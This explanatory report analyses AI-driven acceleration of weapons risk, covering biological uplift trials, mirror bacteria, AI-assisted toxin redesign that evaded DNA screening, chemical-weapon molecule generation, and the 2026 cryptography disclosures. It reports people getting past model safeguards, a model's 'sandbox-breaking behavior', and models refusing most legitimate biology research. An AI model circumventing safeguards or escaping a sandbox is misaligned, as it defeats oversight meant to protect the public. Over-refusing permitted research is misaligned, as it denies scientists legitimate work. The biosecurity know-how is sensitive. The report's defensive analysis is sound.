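They expect a gradual start, because people would have to build the first capable robots. In early 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They hope mass production will cut the cost of robots as it did for solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. That comparison may be too optimistic, because robots have dozens of joints that wear out, while solar panels have no moving parts.

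An industrial explosion would speed up production of drones, interceptors and warheads, but do little for cyber tools or agents that spread by themselves. It would also be hard to hide, since new mines and power stations are visible to satellites. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an economy that produces a thousand times today's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, or about 12 million. They think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, but that vastly larger ones could. Some climate scientists think today's arsenals could already cause one.

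Industrial capacity has not limited nuclear arsenals for a long time. The world economy has more than doubled since 1986, but governments have cut the number of warheads by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000, because they decided they had enough. Effective missile defences could make them want more. If a defence lets through 9 per cent of surviving warheads instead of 90 per cent, the other side needs ten times as many to threaten the same damage. Huge arsenals are therefore more likely to follow good missile defences than to precede them. There is no obvious point at which an army has enough drones, so cheap mass production would probably increase the number of drones before the number of warheads.

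### More dangers, or less time for each

Quick succession could be dangerous because it could bring more dangerous technologies in total or leave less time to prepare for each one.

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology can't be uninvented. Physicists learned only by investigating that nuclear bombs need rare materials and large plants. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home.

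Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and at least a few people would cause enormous harm if they could. Leaving it would take much stronger policing and global governance, which could be abused.

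Several technologies can also add up to a large risk even if none is likely to be catastrophic by itself. If ten technologies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). With twenty technologies, it would be 64 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the totals assume that the risks are independent. If one great war were the cause in every case, the risks would overlap and the total would be lower.

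Faster arrival raises the total risk even if the number of technologies stays at ten. Suppose the 5 per cent risk for each technology assumes that governments have had time to prepare, and that the risk is 10 per cent if they haven't. If the ten arrive so fast that governments can prepare for only one, the total risk rises from 40 to 63 per cent. The same few specialists and officials may also have to handle the advice and negotiations for all ten.

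But compression can also reduce danger. Suppose a weapon with no defence against it carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If the defence arrives after 20 years, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If research on the defence goes ten times faster and people put it to use after two years, the risk is only 2 per cent. This benefit depends on whether people can field defences as fast as AI designs them. They might manage that with a software patch, but probably not with a vaccine or a treaty.

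### The compressed century

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this shortage of time by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The atomic bomb comes about seven months after the Second World War begins, and nuclear close calls happen more than once a year on average. The Cuban missile crisis, which really lasted 13 days, takes 31 hours, and the Soviet submarine officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to persuade the captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

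President Kennedy had six days between seeing photographs of the Soviet missiles and announcing a naval blockade. At ten times the speed, he would have had about 14 hours. Many of his advisers at first favoured air strikes, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

The example exaggerates in one respect, because faster research would not by itself make ships cross the Atlantic sooner or force a president to answer in 20 minutes, though faster weapons might. The time between crises is a better guide to the effect of faster research. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests. In the compressed century, that interval lasts less than 22 months. Governments would have less time to learn from each close call before the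 next weapon changed the problem.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A real discovery recently put governments under this kind of pressure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

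The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This secrecy made the warning harder to understand. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. That day, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to recent Anthropic papers that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the new algorithms. Readers could have thought the new algorithms were at fault until Whitehouse said the next day that the discovery concerned other algorithms, already in use. On 5 December the companies confirmed that the new standards were not affected.

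Secrecy also works only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, as Pruet and colleagues recall, but academic researchers later discovered it independently and published it. Anthropic and OpenAI had likewise found cryptographic weaknesses independently. The NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both appear to be continuing, arguing that a pause would not stop adversaries.

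Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that eight technology companies backed the call for a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. US federal agencies have until 2030, which the president had already brought forward from 2035. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030 and everything else by 2035, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. A few months of AI research exposed weaknesses that some governments will take four to nine years to remove.

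The circumstances were favourable. The discoverers wanted to help the defenders, and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The US standards agency began collecting new methods in 2016 because of the threat from quantum computers and published the first finished standards in 2024. If AI had exposed the same weaknesses in 2016, governments would have had no new standard to switch to.

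## Biological weapons

A biological weapon is a germ, or a toxin made by a living thing, used deliberately to harm people, animals or crops. Biology dominates the debate about AI and mass killing because some germs multiply after their release. An attacker who used one would not need an industry like the Manhattan Project's, because infected people would produce more of the germ. If each infected person infects two others, one case grows to a total of about 2,000 after ten rounds of infection and about two million after twenty. Immunity and people's precautions would slow any real outbreak.

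The main barrier to making a contagious biological weapon is knowledge and skill, and AI can supply at least the knowledge. This applies less to agents such as anthrax, which do not spread from person to person, because an attacker would have to make and disperse enough to reach every victim. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans both kinds of weapon but does not provide for inspectors.

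### A lower barrier and a higher ceiling

AI could lower the barrier to biological weapons by helping people with little training make known agents, which would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. It could also raise the ceiling on harm by helping skilled scientists and governments make agents worse than any that exist, which would increase the damage one attack could do. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other, though commentators often conflate them. For example, a chatbot that explains textbook laboratory work to a student adds little to what a state laboratory can do, and a program that designs new viruses is useless to someone who cannot grow cells.

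The two dangers also call for different countermeasures. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme, according to the policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

AI companies base their safety rules on the same distinction. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to make new ones. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds make nearly the same distinction.

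Specialists disagree about which danger matters more. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the main danger is wider access to such weapons. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London stresses that AI amplifies existing expertise. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, relaying a Guardian article, reports that experts see the more immediate risk in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff.

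### Trials with novices

The best evidence about the barrier comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that medical researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught them any techniques beyond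 safety.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who used the internet without AI. AI seemed to help most with keeping human cells alive and growing, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

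The trial is weaker evidence of "no effect" than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. The trial does make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can only describe. Biologists call such hands-on know-how tacit knowledge.

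*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later reanalysed the trial using the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, assembling pieces of DNA, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used suitable materials with a suitable method, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was up to 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models. The paper also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial might well find a larger uplift.

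Their colleagues at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity specialists should not rely on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site results support this argument only in part. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, but very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

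The other laboratory evidence is thinner. A 2025 trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had only ten participants and found a slight, statistically insignificant benefit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported stronger effects for novices. In its internal studies, novices with an AI model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more did better. By contrast, Hong and colleagues found that heavier use did not predict success. AISI reported its results in December 2025 without publishing the details, so outsiders cannot tell why the findings differ.

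### Trials on paper

AI makes much more difference when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with or without mid-2025 AI models. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models alone often beat the novices using them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

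AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a similar result for written plans. The odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet. The ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the AI group would have.

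The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found one, with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit much of the added danger. The same group had overestimated how many novices would finish in 2025, with or without AI, so their forecasts deserve some caution.

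### What the newest models can do

Both leading American developers now treat their models as possibly having already lowered the barrier to biological weapons. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, released in November 2026, meet its High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to the company's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic treats its Claude Mythos models as past CB-1 but short of CB-2. For Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the series, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

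The company's decision that a model has crossed such a threshold is precautionary. It does not show that anyone has used the model to make a weapon, and the tests behind it mostly measure knowledge. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found that it answered about 61 per cent of the questions correctly on a difficult virology test, where the expert baseline is about 22 per cent. That was about three points better than its predecessor, but it did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) concludes that the model shows no distinct step change. When scores are this far above the experts', the tests also measure little of what remains hard, which is mostly laboratory work.

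To test whether a model crosses the second, higher threshold, Anthropic has expert teams use it to plan difficult projects. In the November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, one scenario involved viruses that infect only bacteria and another involved rare-earth elements. Most participants said they could not have done the work in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing it unaided would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* agrees that the model falls short of the threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed it. Without a fixed threshold, a company whose models improve in small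 steps may never see a clear point at which to stop.

Trials with trained scientists point the same way. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes trials in which biologists with doctorates planned difficult virology work. Those who had the model scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. These trials assessed only plans, and the laboratory trials all used novices. Researchers have therefore studied trained scientists the least, although they are the people AI is most likely to help first.

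### New genomes and new proteins

AI design tools bear more directly than chatbots on how harmful biological weapons could become. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, released the first complete virus genomes written by AI. The models had learned patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The team built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 became working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* also describes this result.

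This is a real advance in what machines can design, but it is far from producing a weapon. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. The team started from a well-studied natural virus with only 11 genes, and the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Success also depended on cheap tests in dishes of bacteria. Nobody can safely test whether a virus would spread among people, and animal experiments are an imperfect guide. A designer of a human pathogen would therefore have much less feedback, at least until predictions become far more reliable.

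Protein design has moved from specialised programs into general-purpose models. OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That is an excellent rate for drug developers, who need only one good binder to start from. But a protein that binds to its target in a test tube may not have an effect in a body. Proteins also do not copy themselves, so anyone using one as a weapon would have to manufacture every dose. The same applies to AI-designed toxins.

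Developers sometimes keep the most sensitive biological design tools private, or publish only a partial description of them, but this may only delay capable imitators. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from the scientific literature. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed reached between 78 and 107 per cent of the published performance on this test.

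Robots could also reduce the need for skilled lab workers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. The person requesting an experiment no longer needed laboratory skills, but the people running the facility did, and they could at least refuse a suspicious request.

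In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases, one involving bird flu, in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some looked for ways around its refusals. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, as Digi24 notes, so the purpose of a request is seldom clear from the request alone. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy still considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to a New York Times analysis reported by the Greek site enikos.gr, though this could change as models built for biology improve. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

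### Mirror organisms

The most extreme example of a higher ceiling, a mirror bacterium, does not depend on AI. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same version. Their proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and their DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be an entire cell made of such molecules.

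In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so much of the human immune response might not detect a mirror bacterium. Animals and plants might be equally exposed, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not attack it. If it found enough nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it could spread irreversibly through the environment. The scientists judged that making such a cell was at least a decade away. One of the lead authors, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

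They recommended that researchers not create mirror organisms without strong evidence of safety, but continue to work on mirror molecules. Conferences followed in 2025, beginning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Some scientists doubt the worst case because a mirror bacterium might grow poorly on the food available in nature. Others worry that rules meant for mirror cells will hamper useful chemistry. Nobody can settle whether the worst case is realistic without coming close to creating a mirror organism, which is a good reason to hold back while little is lost by waiting.

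Mirror life matters for AI mainly as a test of whether a model could lead someone to a danger that experts have not yet published. Kevin Esvelt of MIT ran such a test shortly before the warning came out and reported it in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). Trained biologists with a chatbot from late 2024 were no better at predicting what a mirror bacterium would do than biologists without one. The chatbot reasoned well only when someone who already knew the answer guided it. The study was tiny, and the model is now two years old. AI could also shorten the decade or more that the scientists expected to have if it solves some of the steps that chemists still cannot do.

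### The record of past programmes

Germs are plentiful in nature, but terrorists have killed very few people with them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and members with scientific degrees. Its attempts to attack Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, partly because its anthrax strain was harmless. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill 13 people on the underground in 1995. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several specialists cite the sarin attack as a warning about AI and biology. That attack was chemical, though, and the cult's earlier failures show how hard biological attacks were even for a rich group.

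In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that their sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, though some people dispute this. If the FBI was right, an expert with access to professional facilities carried out the deadliest modern biological attack in the West.

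Governments have gone much further. Japan's army spread plague and cholera in China during the Second World War. The United States ran a biological weapons programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. Governments have largely avoided using contagious germs in war since 1945, and one likely reason is that an outbreak might spread to the attacker's own population. AI could weaken that restraint if it let attackers quickly develop a vaccine in advance, though vaccinating a whole country in secret would be hard. Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, warns that AI could design agents that existing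 methods cannot trace to the source of an attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

An attacker has to acquire an agent, grow it, produce it in a usable form and deliver it, and must avoid discovery throughout. The chance of the whole plan working is roughly the product of the chances of each part:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Suppose a novice has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each of five steps. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If AI made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which is close to the Active Site estimate for a typical laboratory task, the chance of completing all five would rise to 0.42⁵, or 1.3 per cent. The attacker would still almost certainly fail, but would be more than five times as likely to succeed. If AI helped with only two of the five steps, the chance would only about double. These numbers are invented,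 and real steps are not independent, since someone who is good at one is probably good at others.

Which of these cases applies depends on the steps that the trials left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and nobody had to produce or deliver a weapon. The sceptical reading of history is that these stages defeated even well-funded groups. The alternative is that groups like Aum failed through basic mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser would have caught, and that AI is now such an adviser. Both seem partly right. Advice might have prevented some of Aum's errors, but it would not have given the cult a safe way to test whether its weapon worked. Delivery is the easier part for a contagious agent, because infected people do most of the spreading.

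### Keeping dangerous help away from attackers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block hazardous conversations. These safeguards have become much stronger. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get round the biological safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. But AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

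Layered safeguards help when one layer fails. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers switched off, refused only 2 per cent of requests for help evading DNA order screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI fixed the fault before release, and versions with full safeguards had refused every request even before the fix.

Stricter blocking hinders legitimate research, because studying a dangerous virus and developing a vaccine against it involve much the same questions. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocks fell by about another 40 per cent from the previous version with Fable 5.2, though the model still refuses most biology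 research tasks (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar schemes for vetted users.

These safeguards don't prevent misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, because users can cheaply remove their refusals. In late 2025, AISI estimated that such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on the leading models therefore delay misuse by months, which helps only if someone uses that time to prepare.

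DNA-order screening works at a later stage, whichever AI model an attacker used. Making a virus from its sequence normally requires DNA from a specialist company. Many companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check customers' identities, but a voluntary system does not cover companies that choose not to join. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that some screening software missed them. Software makers issued updates before publication that caught most but not all of the altered versions. On SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored about 70 per cent, slightly less than its predecessor.

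Scientists and AI executives called for tighter controls on synthetic DNA in an open letter in June 2026. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering it, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a summary of a *Science* article that Homeland Security Newswire carried in November. Screening DNA orders deserves a high priority because it checks a physical step that advice cannot replace, though it does nothing about agents taken from nature or a laboratory freezer.

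### Living through an outbreak

If prevention fails, the speed of detection matters a great deal. If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak four weeks earlier means starting the response with one-sixteenth as many cases. Public health laboratories can search sewage for unfamiliar genetic material without guessing the agent in advance. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the British government has devoted part of its new AI Biosecurity Lab to detection, and the lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in computing and access to models.

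Clean air and masks also work against agents that nobody has identified. Epidemiologists describe spread by the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak shrinks when *R* falls below 1. If *R* is 2.5 and better air cuts transmission by 40 per cent, *R* becomes 1.5 and the outbreak still grows. If masks cut the remainder by another 40 per cent, *R* becomes 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Neither measure has to be nearly perfect, provided that both are in place and most infections happen where they apply, though protection would be weakest in homes.

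Ultraviolet light could provide much of the protection against airborne germs indoors. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber and found that lamps giving off far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, cut their number by 98 per cent. The experiment did not measure infections among people, and researchers still have to establish how harmful the ozone from such lamps is and how well the lamps work in busy buildings. Ultraviolet light, filters and masks would probably also work against mirror bacteria, since none of them depends on the handedness of molecules. Reusable respirators are the easiest of these defences to stockpile, and essential workers would need them first.

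Vaccines take the longest. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's sequence in January 2020, but the first approval of a fully tested vaccine came 326 days after the sequence was published. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so faster design by AI would save little unless those stages also speed up. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the interval to 100 days. If infections doubled every week and nothing else slowed them, they would still grow about 20,000-fold in that time.

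## Chemical weapons and toxins

A chemical weapon kills or injures people with a poison. Unlike a germ, the poison does not multiply after its release. Victims may carry traces of it to rescuers on their clothes, but they cannot produce more. The number of deaths therefore depends on how much poison the attacker makes and how much of it reaches people:

*deaths ≤ Q × f ÷ L*

Here *Q* is the quantity released, *f* the fraction that people absorb, and *L* the dose that kills one person. The formula gives an upper limit, because some victims absorb far more than a lethal dose and others too little to die. To kill a hundred times as many people, an attacker needs a hundred times as much poison or a delivery method that is a hundred times as efficient. A germ that each patient passes to two others would achieve the same increase in seven more rounds of infection.

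Most of a poison released outdoors never reaches anyone. In the First World War, armies released about 124,000 tonnes of poison gas and killed about 90,000 soldiers with it, more than a tonne for each death. Nerve agents, which German chemists discovered in the 1930s, are far more poisonous, but governments have carried out all the largest attacks. Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. In 2013 Syrian government forces fired at least ten rockets into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), though some counts are lower. Syria then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Inspectors found a large undeclared quantity as recently as May 2026, after the government that hid it had fallen. States with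 chemical plants and rockets can make and use these weapons without AI.

Murder takes much less poison than battlefield use. Britain accuses Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It also says that Russia "highly likely" killed Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found in the skin of a South American frog (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Russia denies these accusations. Toxins count as both chemical and biological weapons, because living things make them but they do not multiply. They are hard to trace, and Britain supports a plan for an international network of laboratories that could identify them, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW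 113th Executive Council*.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons concerned only *L*, the lethal dose. According to *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022), a Swiss government laboratory had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to a conference to discuss how the company's technology might be misused. Its software generates new molecules and scores them, adding points for a useful effect on the body and deducting them for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the company's staff changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity.

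*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reports that in under six hours a drug-discovery model proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold the researchers had chosen. Some were known nerve agents absent from the training data. Others were new, and the model predicted that they would be more toxic than publicly known agents. The researchers published the result as a warning to their field. They did not make any of the molecules or examine whether anyone could.

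Toxicity scores are only predictions. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), reviews the software that produces them. The OPCW checks compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. The review cites a model that classified chemicals correctly 87 per cent of the time on average across nine standard toxicity tests. That is better than animal tests, whose results match 81 per cent of the time when the tests are repeated.

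A search for something very rare turns up mostly false alarms. Suppose that one molecule in a thousand is as poisonous as a nerve agent, and that a model correctly classifies 87 per cent of these molecules and 87 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 molecules, it would correctly flag 87 and wrongly flag about 13,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged molecules would be as poisonous as a nerve agent. The model in the 2022 experiment probably did better, since it rediscovered real nerve agents, but nobody knows how many of its new molecules would be as deadly as it predicted. A molecule that is deadly in laboratory tests can also be useless as a weapon because it is too hard to make or breaks down too soon.

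Evidence from medicine since then suggests that these obstacles are real but can be overcome. The OPCW's working group notes that several AI-designed drug candidates have reached phase 2 clinical trials. So chemists can make molecules that AI designs, and some are promising enough to test in patients. But drug companies did years of laboratory work to get that far, and they could test their candidates openly.

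Chris von Csefalvay raised a different objection to the warning in *A different shade of grey* (2022), arguing that the world already has more than enough chemical agents, so a machine that suggests new ones adds little. Bajema and Zarka agree that there is little incentive to innovate where existing agents work. This argument is convincing for terrorist groups, which struggle to make even one agent and could not use 40,000 candidates.

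A new agent could help a state conceal what it has done, because detectors usually identify a substance by comparing its signal with a library of known ones, and inspectors rely partly on lists of controlled chemicals. The OPCW's working group estimates that thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and lie outside the present controls. The ban on chemical weapons covers any poison used as a weapon, listed or not, so using a new molecule this way would still be illegal. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents in secret without AI, and the OPCW added them to its lists only in 2020, after one was used in an attack in England. AI could let more states develop new agents in secret, and do so faster.

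### Redesigned toxins

Many toxins are proteins, which a laboratory can produce from DNA that encodes them. This is why the Microsoft study mentioned in the previous section examined the screening of DNA orders. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft bioengineer, used protein-design tools to alter the sequences of poisons such as ricin and botulinum toxin while keeping the shape that makes them work (*Made-to-order bioweapons?*).

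Wittmann and colleagues generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening programs, according to heise online's *Study*. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands passed undetected. In a second trial, after the software makers had updated the programs, they caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. Someone who ordered a hundred such variants would therefore expect about three to pass and the rest to set off alarms.

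The study was done entirely on computers and nobody made a toxin, so it is unknown how many of the variants that passed screening would have been toxic. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the updated screening programs hold up well against today's design tools, and they cite a laboratory test with harmless proteins that offers some further reassurance. However, they expect this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve. They keep their detailed data off the public internet and release it on request through a biosecurity organisation.

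An attacker whose order went undetected would still have to produce and deliver every dose. The redesigned toxin is at most as poisonous as the original.

### What the chemical weapons inspectors expect

The OPCW made AI a priority before most arms-control bodies did. At a meeting in spring 2025, its director-general also encouraged its scientific advisers not to neglect other technologies (OPCW, 2025). The 15 members of the working group on AI met in The Hague and Shanghai that year and heard 26 presentations.

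The working group's March 2026 report gives two reasons why few people have been able to make nerve agents. Chemists needed long hands-on experience, especially in fixing failed reactions and scaling up production, and they needed ingredients and equipment that are hard to buy unnoticed. The working group thinks AI weakens the first barrier, because software that plans chemical reactions can now do some of the work that used to require experience. Some vendors offer such software without checking who is using it.

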